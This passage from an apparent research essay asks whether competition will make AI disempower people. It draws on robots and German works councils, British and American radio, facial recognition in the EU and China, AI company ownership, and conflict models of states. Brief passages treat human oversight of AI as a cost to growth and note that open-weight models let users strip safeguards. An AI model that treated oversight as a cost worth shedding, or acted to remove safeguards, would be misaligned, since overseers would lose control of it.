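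Ten doublings reduce a cost of $100 to about $11. So which technology is most competitive depends partly on which one people bought before it was competitive. Barnett and colleagues could answer that solar power would have become cheap eventually. That may be true, but if it had happened thirty years later, people would have kept burning coal in the meantime.

Drago hopes to repeat this with AI that assists people instead of replacing them. Workers who fear for their jobs would pay for tools that keep them competitive. They outnumber the companies trying to automate, so he expects developers of such tools to get feedback and improve faster. He proposes AI systems that each serve one person, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He admits that this market could collapse if many people lost their incomes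 first.

But solar panels and coal plants are different machines, so subsidizing solar panels doesn't improve coal plants. An AI system that is very good at helping a lawyer draft contracts may need few changes to draft them alone. Funding AI that assists workers could therefore speed up their replacement. Narrow tools avoid most of this problem, since a program that predicts protein shapes can't replace the scientists who use it. But they do much less than a general system, and Drago doesn't claim to know that a combination of them could compete with such a system.

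Current AI's performance does not settle the dispute, because both sides could have predicted it. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart described an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but none reliably met the organisation's standards, and they struggled to design experiments and interpret the results. People who use AI as an assistant still have an advantage in such work, but Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to assist people before it replaces them.

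### A version that evidence could refute

After discussing nuclear power and cloning, Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago objects that nothing could refute this narrower claim. If people don't develop a technology, defenders of the claim can always say that the technology's advantages weren't overwhelming.

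The charge is partly right. There is nothing wrong with limiting a claim, and anyone can check whether coal was a cheap substitute for nuclear power. But Barnett and colleagues do not say how large an advantage must be or how soon it must come, and they judge each technology's advantages already knowing what happened to it. They also allow for delay without saying how much, so they can still say that a technology missing for fifty years is on its way. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that scientific proof cannot settle which time frame is appropriate for forecasts of advanced AI.

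A testable version of the claim would define these terms in advance. For example, it could be that at least one of several rival states or firms will develop a technology within twenty years if well-informed people at the time think it is feasible, expect it to give its first users a large economic or military advantage within ten years, and know of no substitute that would cost less than twice as much.

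Historians could test this claim on past cases. Maas has collected about 160 candidate technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. Historians could add a similar number that people did develop, and ask experts to rate each one's advantages using only documents from before anyone knew the outcome. The claim would cover nuclear weapons, which several states built, but not human cloning, whose benefits would come too slowly. If a third of the technologies it covers were still undeveloped after twenty years, the claim would be false. If nearly all of them existed, Drago's charge would be much weaker.

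The same test could apply to AI. Developers already expect very large profits from systems that can do most human work, and several are trying to build them. If experts agreed that these systems were feasible and had no cheap substitute, but every company and state that could afford to build them chose not to for twenty years, Barnett and colleagues would be wrong.

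## Whether one technology has supported different owners, uses and rules

Even if several companies would build much the same AI anyway, countries might still use, own and govern it differently. Researchers can't rerun history to test this, but they can compare countries, which have often adopted the same machine at about the same time under different institutions. The most useful comparisons also show whether people had more say as a result, because two arrangements can differ formally and still leave people equally powerless.

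### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

An industrial robot is a machine that runs without an operator and that engineers can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding or packing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied how robots affected local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of the robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure from its industries:

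exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers)

Suppose 20% of a town's jobs are in car making, which added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, and its other industries added none. The town's exposure is then 20 robots per 1,000 workers. An industry might have bought robots because of a problem found only in America, such as worsening labour relations. To filter out such causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo used how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe.

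"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per 1,000 workers in an area lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. That is a local loss of about six jobs per robot. Other areas gained from cheaper goods and higher profits, so the paper's model gives a smaller national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42% of wages.

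*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but the same areas gained about two jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that serve other businesses, such as cleaning and security companies. Total employment and average wages hardly changed. Dauth and colleagues calculated the margins of error in two ways, and under the more cautious one neither the job losses nor the gains are statistically distinguishable from zero.

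They also followed about 720,000 people who had worked in manufacturing in 1994. Workers in industries that added many robots were more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a different occupation. Those who had to leave their plants lost earnings. Machine operators did worst. Over twenty years, those in heavily exposed industries earned less than those in lightly exposed ones, by a total of about 41% of a year's pay. Much of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from firms hiring fewer young people, who found work in services instead.

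The two countries differed in much besides their institutions, so Germany might have done better even if its unions had made no difference. In a 2017 column republished by the Japanese research institute RIETI, the German researchers described an earlier version of their study and reported that Germany had 7.6 robots per 1,000 workers and the United States 1.6. Manufacturing employed about a quarter of German workers and less than 9% of American ones. Germany also makes many robots itself. In the 2021 study, nearly all the gains in services came from robots in the car industry, which exports heavily.

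### Unions and works councils

Comparing regions within Germany avoids most of these problems. Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment about a third as much in regions with strong unions as in regions with weak ones. But they warn that the regions may differ in other ways, and the estimates are so imprecise that the gap could be due to chance.

*Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) provides better evidence by studying individual workplaces. German employees can elect a works council, which has a say over working hours and monitoring, and can veto dismissals unless a labour court overrules it. The researchers matched each worker in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in a plant without robots. They did this separately for plants with and without councils.

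The arrival of robots raised workers' chance of keeping their jobs by about four percentage points in plants with a council, but not in plants without one. Councils also raised the wages of older workers and those doing routine manual work by about 3.5%, mainly by preventing pay cuts. Plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots, and they bought better ones, trained more of their workers and became more productive. Councils are much more common in large plants, so other differences between the plants may explain part of these results.

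The councils improved job security where workers were easy to replace, but made no difference where employers would have struggled to find new staff, because those employers kept their workers anyway. This counts against the strongest version of the view that people have influence only while employers need them. But the plants still needed some workers, and a parliament that depended on workers' votes had given the councils their powers.

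Studies of other places have had mixed results. Findeisen and colleagues cite research that found robots increased employment in Japan. *Automation, Trade Unions and Involuntary Atypical Employment* (2024) covers 13 European Union countries, where robots pushed more people into part-time and temporary jobs they did not want. This effect was smaller where union agreements covered more workers. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany with weak unions.

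*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) found a contrasting pattern across 28 democracies, where stronger unions went with larger losses of industrial jobs among young and less educated workers. Unions may have protected their members at the expense of people firms had not yet hired. The German regions do not fit this explanation, since robots reduced young people's entry into manufacturing less where unions were strong.

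Robots may also weaken the unions that soften their effects. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated union membership by region in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to those with weak ones. *Unions and robots* also links automation to union decline, though researchers dispute the effect. If the effect is real, a country could protect its workers from one generation of machines but have weaker unions when the next arrives.

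German workers were better able to keep their jobs than to share in the gains from robots. The 2017 column found that robots raised productivity but not average wages, so most of the benefit went to the owners. It suggested that unions may have accepted lower pay in return for job security.

### Public and commercial radio

In early 1922, neither Britain nor the United States had settled who should run radio stations or who should pay for them. The Americans licensed hundreds of stations, and private networks that sold advertising came to dominate. The British chose a single broadcaster, banned it from advertising and funded it with a licence fee.

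British officials justified this by pointing to chaos on the American airwaves, but Prosser (2018) shows in *Marconi Proposes* that they misrepresented what was happening there. Herbert Hoover, then American commerce secretary, had warned of "frantic chaos" if millions of people tried to use radio as a telephone. Officials and their allies in Parliament repeated the phrase as though he had described broadcasting. They also complained about American radio advertising when there was hardly any. A New York station that sold airtime broadcast its first paid programme that August, months after Britain had decided on its ban.

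The Post Office, which regulated radio, did not plan a monopoly either. In May 1922 it invited manufacturers to a meeting to agree on how to share wavelengths. Prosser found a transcript in which Godfrey Isaacs, managing director of the Marconi company, proposed a single broadcaster instead. Britain could therefore have chosen a different arrangement, and the few identifiable people who chose this one did so partly because of a false picture of the alternative.

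The difference lasted for decades. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) began as a commercial company and became a public body in 1927, as Fleming recounts in *Public service broadcasting*. Briggs (1961), in *The Birth of Broadcasting*, dates the end of its television monopoly to 1955, when commercial television arrived. The BBC kept its radio monopoly until 1973.

Most of western Europe later allowed private broadcasters too. According to the film news site Cineuropa, the public monopolies that other European countries set up after the Second World War lasted until the 1980s. The political scientist Peter Humphreys describes Germany's change as part of a trend across the continent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe Pries Open Austrian TV Monopoly* reported in 1994 that Austria had been almost alone in still refusing to license private competitors. Most of Austria's private radio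 stations were on air by April 1998, according to Media Landscapes, a guide to national media.

Broadcasting monopolies have disappeared from western Europe, including Britain's, which lasted two generations. This partly supports the view that competition decides how broadcasting is organised and that the monopolies only delayed a commercial system. But richer or stronger rivals did not obviously force the change. Austria ended its monopoly after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it violated freedom of expression, as the Council of Europe's *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* explains. Cable and satellite had also made room for many more channels, so the technology was no longer the same. And the British and American systems still differ, because the BBC is funded mainly by its licence fee, while the American Congress withdrew federal money from public broadcasting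 in 2025.

It is hard to say whether American or British listeners had more power. Americans could switch stations, but owners and advertisers decided what those stations broadcast. British listeners had only the BBC, which refused to let the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, speak on air during the General Strike of 1926.

Germany shows a clearer effect on power. By the late 1930s, more than three-quarters of households in both Britain and Germany had a radio, according to *A History of Western Society*. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with good and bad reception. Radio reduced the Nazi vote until 1932, while democratic governments influenced the political news. Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the airwaves weeks before the March 1933 election, and by that election radio was increasing the Nazi vote.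 The state controlled radio throughout, so the effect depended on who controlled the state.

### Facial recognition in Europe and China

A facial recognition system measures the features of a face and searches a database for a match. Police in Paris and Shanghai could run the same software, but French and Chinese law allow very different uses of it.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, the country must have a law permitting it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start before getting approval. The Act does not cover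 national security.

The EU's AI Act is also more lenient about searches of recorded footage, which it treats as high-risk but legal. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and the European Parliament and member states later backed a delay.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, but whether it did depends partly on whether a quick search of recorded images counts as live. That June, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest despite a ban, and the police later said they would not punish those who took part.

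China regulates facial recognition too, but its rules restrict companies much more than the police. Since June 2025, businesses have generally had to offer people another way to prove their identity, and those that store the faces of 100,000 or more people have had to register with the authorities. Cameras in public places are legal if the authorities decide that public security requires them.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese officials used this freedom. They combined records of about three million government contracts with reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software. To test whether the software reduced protests, the researchers used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather increased protests less in areas that had bought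 more of the software.

The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more new software for both government and commercial customers, and were more likely to export it. So the technology was not quite constant, because a government that wanted to control protest paid for improvements that other countries could then buy.

This is strong evidence that facial recognition can reduce people's power, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is what protects Europeans, who could protest freely before it existed. Britain is outside the EU and has no law specifically about live facial recognition. Its police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with it in 2024, according to the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. British people can still march against the government and vote it out, which suggests that courts and elections matter more than this one rule. The AI Act could matter more if a government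 tried to weaken those protections, as the Hungarian case suggests, but it has been in force too briefly for anyone to know.

### Who owns today's leading AI

The developers of today's leading models have very different owners. Anyone can buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes that give them just over half of the total. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had chosen a more unusual structure for its stock market listing. Under that structure, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company.

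China's Moonshot is a private company, but it publishes the weights of its models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months.

Publishing a model's weights has changed deployment most. A ministry or an advice charity can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep its files private, and the developer can't later raise the price or withdraw access. Criminals and secret police have the same freedom, and can also remove the model's safeguards. Publishing weights is a decision about access, and it doesn't require a particular kind of owner. Meta, a listed company with a controlling founder, published the weights of its Llama models.

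The legal differences between Google and Anthropic have had much less visible effect. Both sell assistants to the public and AI agents to businesses, and Google offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Their policies on military and police work have sometimes differed. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

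Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can turn down a powerful customer even when doing so does the developer some harm. It is weak evidence that the trust was responsible, because the company's leaders made and defended the decision. Alphabet's founders have enough votes to make the same choice but did not. Founder control can give a company more freedom to resist its investors, but the founders decide how to use that freedom.

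None of these structures gives a vote to users or to the workers whom AI might replace. A trust could still protect their interests, and a case in which trustees replaced directors to prevent a profitable use of AI would be better evidence that it does. Without such a case, the variety in how AI companies are owned doesn't show that ordinary people have more influence under one structure than another.

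### How much AI people use in different countries

Countries with access to much the same models also use them to very different extents. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 46% in Norway and 28% in the United States, where companies had built most of the leading models. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones.

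These differences may not last. The share for the whole EU rose from 13.5% to 20% in one year, and countries with low use tend to be poorer or to have fewer digital skills, both of which can change. Differences in use are also a poor guide to power. Norway and the United Arab Emirates are both among the heaviest users of AI, but Norwegians can remove their government at an election and people in the Emirates can't.

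In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of conversations with Claude, found that people in countries with low use were more likely to hand over a whole task, while people in countries with higher use more often worked through the task with the model. This held even after adjusting for differences in the tasks. If people simply delegated more as they grew used to AI, we would expect the opposite.

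However, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Businesses that built Claude into their own software automated 77% of their uses. Models have since become much better at working alone, so all countries could delegate more even if their habits still differ.

### Which differences affected people's power

Differences in a technology's owners, uses and rules matter for disempowerment only if they change whether people can refuse, protest, bargain or remove those in charge. They did so in the cases of German works councils, German radio and Chinese facial recognition. The contrast between British and American radio mostly shows that one technology can have different owners for a long time. Today's AI also varies in ownership and use, but so far there is little evidence that this affects people's power in these ways. In all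 these cases, employers and governments still needed large numbers of people, which is also the main limit of the evidence from oil states.

| Technology | What was roughly constant | What varied | How long | Effect on people's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, United States and Germany | Type of robot | Labour institutions, but also industry and exports | About two decades | Unclear between countries; works councils gave German employees more say over dismissals |
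| Radio, Britain and United States | Broadcasting technology | Public monopoly or commercial networks | 33 years for all broadcasting, about 50 for radio | Hard to compare; both gave listeners little control |
| Radio, Germany | Receivers and transmitters | Who controlled the state | Reversed within weeks in 1933 | Large: radio first hindered the Nazis, then helped them |
| Facial recognition, EU and China | Matching software | Limits on police, courts and elections | EU ban since 2025 | Reduced protest in China; effect of the EU ban unknown |
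| Leading AI models | Similar abilities, a few months apart | Owners, voting rights and access to weights | A few years at most | Open weights give users more control; no clear effect from voting rights |
| AI use by country | Access to much the same models | Share of people and firms using AI, and how much they delegate | A few years, and changing fast | None shown |

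## How strongly competition makes institutions alike

Works councils did not seem to hold German plants back, so rivals without councils had no obvious advantage. Many other arrangements that protect people would hold an institution back to some degree. How long those arrangements last depends on how much they hold it back and on what rivals can do with their advantage.

### When selection produces a single form

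Competitive selection makes firms or states alike only if three conditions hold. Their arrangements must differ in ways that last or that others can copy. Those differences must affect which ones survive. And selection must have time to work before circumstances change and a different arrangement becomes best.

Bakeries meet these conditions well. A city has hundreds of them, a bad one can close within a year, and anyone can see what the busy ones sell. There are only about 200 states, and very few have disappeared through conquest since 1945, so they meet the conditions badly. Governments now change mostly by copying one another, and they may copy the wrong thing.

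In *Historical Government*, for example, the economist Heldring (2025) compared the dates of civil service reform in England and the United States with the growth of their economies, and found that growth came well before the reforms. A poor country that introduced civil service examinations to become rich might therefore have copied a result of English growth instead of its cause. Heldring also cites evidence that such reforms help countries do better afterwards, so copying them might still have been worthwhile.

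### How long a costly arrangement can last

Suppose two countries start at the same size, and one keeps people in charge of work that machines could do alone. If this lowers its yearly growth by s, its size relative to its rival after t years is:

relative size = e^(−st)

If the country grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival (s = 0.01), it falls to half the rival's size in about 69 years. With a gap of ten percentage points, this takes about 7 years.

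The formula does not include the rival's growth rate, so fast growth alone doesn't reduce slack. Slack shrinks if keeping people in charge takes away more growth as growth rises. Suppose human oversight takes away a quarter of a country's potential growth. At 2% growth, that is half a percentage point, and the country falls to half its size relative to the rival in 139 years. If AI raised growth to 40%, the same quarter would be ten points, and the country would fall to half its relative size in 7 years. For comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and some of its main rules may not apply until December 2027.

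Oversight might not continue to reduce growth by a quarter, because people could use AI to help them supervise AI. They could also drop the most expensive checks and keep the most important ones.

A country can also be much smaller than its rival without losing to it. North Korea's economy is less than 3% the size of South Korea's, but its government has nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour, China, that does not want it to collapse. Slack of this kind protects brutal governments like North Korea's as well as decent ones. If a country could survive at 3% of its rival's size, it could start out equal and grow ten percentage points a year more slowly for about 35 years, or one point more slowly for about 350.

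AI could remove the protection that nuclear weapons give small states without changing the size of any economy. If it let a large state find and destroy a small state's nuclear weapons, the small state would suddenly have to match the large one in other ways or give in to its demands.

### What conflict favours

The economists Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, ask which institutions would last if societies spread mainly by invading one another. In their model, societies with the most free resources do best in the long run. Free resources are what a society has left for attack and defence after it has fed its people, given producers enough reason to work, and paid for transfers and its elite's consumption. In some earlier models, efficient institutions win because people move voluntarily to better-run places, but Levine and Modica think this describes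 little of history.

Population provides a simple example:

free resources = output − (population × subsistence per person)

Suppose each person needs one sack of grain a year, and a valley yields 20 sacks multiplied by the square root of its population. With 25 people, it produces 100 sacks and has 75 to spare. With 100 people, it produces 200 and has 100 to spare. With 400 people, it produces 400 and has nothing to spare, so it cannot defend itself. A valley of 100 has the advantage in a conflict because it has the most grain to spare, even though people in a valley of 25 produce twice as much each.

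This result depends on the strong assumptions that a single number measures a society's strength, that people think only about the present and their own piece of land, and that societies affect one another only through conflict. A tiny group of invaders has almost no chance of disrupting an established society, though its chances improve once it is comparable in size. Arrangements last only if each person has a reason to go along with them and the society is willing to expand, because even a strong society eventually loses all its land if it never tries to win any back.

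States are often strong in different ways. After 1805 Britain controlled the sea and Napoleon controlled most of western Europe, and for years neither could defeat the other. Their institutions differed greatly, and a single measure of strength would not show why both survived. The model also leaves out trade and alliances, through which a weak state can make itself useful to a strong one.

In a second model, Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, explain why officials build up state power in the first place. Their officials would rather have jewellery than swords, but they need the swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewellery. Officials first choose how much power to build, and producers then decide how hard to work. A society's institutions determine how freely officials can use their power to tax. Levine and Modica call this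 "exclusiveness". At 0, people can avoid taxes through endless appeals to the courts, and at 1, tax collectors can take what they want at gunpoint. The main equations are:

tax rate = τ × exclusiveness × state power

effort = 1 − tax rate ÷ (1 − c)

Here τ measures how effectively officials can turn power into taxes, and c is part of the cost of working. Each unit of effort produces one unit of output. Officials choose the level of power that leaves them the most revenue after they have paid for it. With illustrative values of τ = 5 and c = 0.2, and with output set to 1,000 when there are no taxes, the equations give these results:

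| Exclusiveness | Tax rate | Output | State power | Left for officials | Producers' gain after tax and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 900 | 64 | 8 | 324 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 750 | 100 | 50 | 225 |
| 1 | 32% | 600 | 64 | 128 | 144 |

State power is greatest in the middle row. Extra swords bring in little tax where courts restrain officials, while unrestrained officials can collect plenty with fewer swords and spend the rest on themselves. Conflict therefore favours the middle society, which is worse for producers than the first but better than the third. The last column leaves out benefits that state power may bring to producers, such as protection from bandits, but modest benefits don't change the order.

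Levine and Modica wrote about societies that need people to produce things. Their reasoning has bleaker implications if machines produce everything. A society would then not need to give people anything to keep output up, and whatever it spent on them would reduce its free resources. Conflict would favour societies that spent as little as possible on ordinary people, provided they used the savings to become stronger.

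*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about which states become strong. In its model, the state and civil society can each invest in their own power. States become most capable when this contest continues, because each side has a reason to keep up with the other. A despotic state that has already subdued its citizens has less reason to improve. If the model is right, a state that protects its citizens' ability to resist it may be a formidable competitor. But this advantage depends on citizens staying strong enough to resist, which is harder if the state no longer needs their work.

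### Why one power did not always win

In Levine and Modica's theory, a region without outside interference should spend most of its history under a hegemon, a single state that dominates it. They calculate that China was under a hegemon for about 72% of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87% of the years from 2686 to 1069 BCE, and Persia for 84% of the years from 550 BCE to 651 CE.

India and continental Europe after the fall of Rome are the main exceptions. Levine and Modica attribute this to outsiders whom geography protected from conquest. England had about 8% of continental Europe's population, but the Channel protected it, and it regularly supported the weaker side in European wars. Central Asia, with about 5% of India's population, was also hard to invade, and its armies repeatedly entered India. Mongolia had less than 0.5% of China's population, so the theory implies it should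 have mattered much less.

The Mongols nevertheless conquered all of China by 1279, so population is a poor measure of how powerful outsiders are. Levine and Modica also knew which regions had hegemons when they looked for the outsiders who explained the exceptions. Their theory would be more convincing if it correctly predicted what happened in regions they had not considered.

Still, their account of outsiders matters for whether different arrangements can survive together. A small power that nobody can conquer may keep a much larger one from taking over, which lets other states keep their own arrangements. A country with a secure nuclear force and its own AI industry might do this today, even if its economy were a small fraction of the size of America's or China's.

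Competition may also favour different forms in different places. According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, competition produces larger but more decentralised empires where systems of states are sparse, and larger but more centralised states where those systems are dense. This holds only where states value their independence. The paper also questions the common idea that foreign rivalry makes rulers extract more from their people, since rulers who face competitors at home already have reason to extract as much as they can.

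### How Europe came to consist of territorial states

In the late Middle Ages, Europe had several kinds of political organisation. Kings ruled territories, Venice and Florence were city-states, and German trading towns belonged to the Hanseatic League, which could fight wars but had no fixed borders. Today nearly all the world's land belongs to states with defined borders and a single highest authority.

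The political scientist Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains the spread of territorial states partly by competitive advantage. Their rulers could standardise things like weights and measures, which made trade easier, and were better able to wage war. He thinks these states also spread because their rulers preferred to recognise and deal with others like themselves. A king could make a treaty that bound everyone within his borders, while the Hanseatic League often could not make its towns keep an agreement.

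The rise of the sovereign state is probably the clearest case of competition reducing the number of political forms, but it took centuries. The Hanseatic League held its last general assembly in 1669, and Venice remained independent until 1797. The state's later spread outside Europe is weaker evidence of convergence, because most countries there did not arrive at it independently. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* points out that the sovereign state first displaced its rivals in Europe and was then transplanted to the rest of the world, often by colonial powers.

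The survivors also remained very different in how they treated people. In 1750 Britain and Russia were both territorial states with large armed forces. Britain had a parliament that controlled taxes, though few people could vote for it, and its farm workers could leave their employers. In Russia, landowners could sell serfs. Competition had given both countries borders and a central government, but it had not determined what a government could do to farmers.

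### Complexity and collapse

Many historians and social scientists once thought that societies advance through stages, from small bands to tribes, chiefdoms and states. Heldring tested this with Seshat, a database of historical societies. He sorted political communities by complexity and recorded what happened to each one next. At every level, communities were at least as likely to become less complex or disappear as to stay the same or become more complex.

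Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) seem to have found the opposite in the same database. They studied 414 societies from 30 regions over about 10,000 years and compared nine characteristics, including population, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. These were so closely correlated that a single dimension, which they called social complexity, captured about three-quarters of the variation.

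For the most part, both findings can be true, because they answer different questions. Knowing which features societies tend to have together doesn't tell us whether societies are getting larger or how often they collapse. Societies with large populations and many officials may usually have writing too, even if most of them eventually collapse.

Heldring's finding that a community's political complexity is not correlated with its size is harder to reconcile with Turchin's analysis, in which population is one of the characteristics that rise together. The difference probably comes from how each study chose its societies and defined complexity. These choices can matter a great deal because historians have only patchy records of many early societies.

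Frequent collapse is evidence against steady progress, but it doesn't refute competitive selection, which works partly by eliminating societies. To test selection, historians would need to know whether the societies that disappeared had less effective arrangements than those that replaced them. Heldring also found that communities with states nearby were less likely to be states themselves, which is harder to reconcile with selection. If rivalry quickly forced neighbours to copy one another, we would expect the reverse. Heldring suggests many people knew what a state was and chose not to have one. A neighbouring state may also sometimes have stopped them from forming their own.

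Rich countries don't all have the same kind of government either. Heldring compared how far countries rely on civil service examinations and how secure officials' jobs are. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and South Korea have stricter examinations and more secure jobs. The Nordic countries, and to a lesser extent the English-speaking ones, have less strict examinations and less secure jobs. The same two patterns appear among the poorest countries, so neither is simply a result of becoming rich. Heldring calls these comparisons tentative, and they concern how states employ officials, not how much say citizens have. But they suggest that more than one way of running a state can support a very productive economy.

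### Rivalry and the spread of machines

Rivalry has a clearer effect on how quickly countries adopt technology. Milner and Solstad studied 20 important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more states rather than concentrated in a few.

Milner and Solstad explain this through domestic politics. New machines threaten existing businesses and jobs, and the people who would lose out often persuade governments to block the machines. Leaders can give in safely when their country's position in the world is secure, but when several rivals might overtake it, falling behind is more dangerous than angering powerful people at home. Milner and Solstad also found that governments' policies to promote technology were related to their worries about foreign competition.

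This evidence is about what countries adopt, not who owns it. Joseph Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or "go under". His government owned the factories it built. Japan's Meiji leaders also feared foreign powers and built factories, but they sold many of them to private owners in the 1880s.

If the pattern holds for AI, a world with several equally strong AI powers would adopt AI faster than one with a dominant leader. People who want competing powers to balance one another would therefore have to accept the risk that these powers would also rush each other into using AI. A dominant power would be freer to adopt AI slowly, but no outsider could make it use that freedom for anyone's benefit.

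### Whether competition can force states to treat people worse

The political scientist Morgan MacInnes addressed this question with Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe in "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024). At Duvenaud's workshop in July 2025, he presented work with Dafoe which argues that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*.

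In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the AI researcher Schaeffer (2025) recorded the talk's argument that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions over time. If a technology gives an advantage to institutions that limit people's welfare, and competition is strong enough, people will end up worse off even if the technology looked harmless.

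Schaeffer wrote that he couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The argument's premises are hard to deny, but they leave open which institutions a technology will favour. Some technologies have made it useful to treat people better. For example, Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after millions of them had fought in an industrial war. To apply the argument to AI, one has to show that AI will make treating people well a disadvantage. Levine and Modica's idea of free resources gives one reason to expect this, while Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives a reason to doubt it.

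Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied directly in the next talk. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones multiply. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports his conclusion that competition can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states. His result is an equilibrium, meaning neither state would gain if it alone changed its behaviour.

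A simple repeated game shows how two rivals could sustain such an equilibrium. Suppose the rulers of each state score 3 points a year if both states protect their citizens. If one state squeezes its citizens to pay for weapons while the other doesn't, its rulers score 5 and the other's score 0. If both squeeze their citizens, the rulers of each score 1. Each state protects its citizens until the other stops, then squeezes them from the following year onwards. Over three years, rulers who break this arrangement at the start score 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 7, while rulers who keep to it score 9. Rulers therefore do better by keeping to the arrangement if they care enough about the third year and beyond.

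But if both states already squeeze their citizens, neither gains by stopping alone, so squeezing is an equilibrium too. Levine and Modica start their 2013 paper from this problem. When people can reward and punish one another in the future, many arrangements can sustain themselves, and something else has to determine which one occurs. Patell and MacInnes could both be right, because Patell's result shows that competition between two states need not destroy welfare, and MacInnes needs to show only that it sometimes does.

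Adding states makes restraint more fragile. Suppose each state has a 1% chance each year of breaking the arrangement, and one breach ends it for everyone. The chance that it lasts 20 years is about 67% with two states but only 13% with ten. The arrangement also fails if the first betrayal is decisive, because a state that loses a war in the first year can't retaliate in the second.

A two-state model is more realistic for AI than for most technologies because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. But American companies also compete with one another, and their rivalry could undermine restraint even if the two governments trusted each other.

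### Whether good values carry a cost of their own

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened the same workshop by asking whether goodness can compete. He wanted to know whether anyone could compete with "locusts", his name for beings that want to use all available resources to multiply as fast as possible.

According to Schaeffer's notes, Carlsmith distinguished two possible disadvantages of building AI with good values. The first is that making AI follow those values reliably may take extra time and money, though better engineering could reduce both. The second is that the values themselves may be a disadvantage. For example, a company that refuses to deceive its customers will lose some sales to one that deceives them, even if both have AI that does exactly what they ask.

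He also distinguished this problem from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so an agreement could help both if they trusted each other to keep it. Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, because they want only to grow and take resources.

Some people hope that good values have no built-in disadvantage because those who hold them can copy whatever works. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, a country that wants to spend its wealth on schools could first invest as ruthlessly as one that wants to build palaces, and spend the money later. Carlsmith gave many reasons this might fail. One difficulty is that people need food and shelter now, and a country that cares about them can't wait until it has won to provide them.

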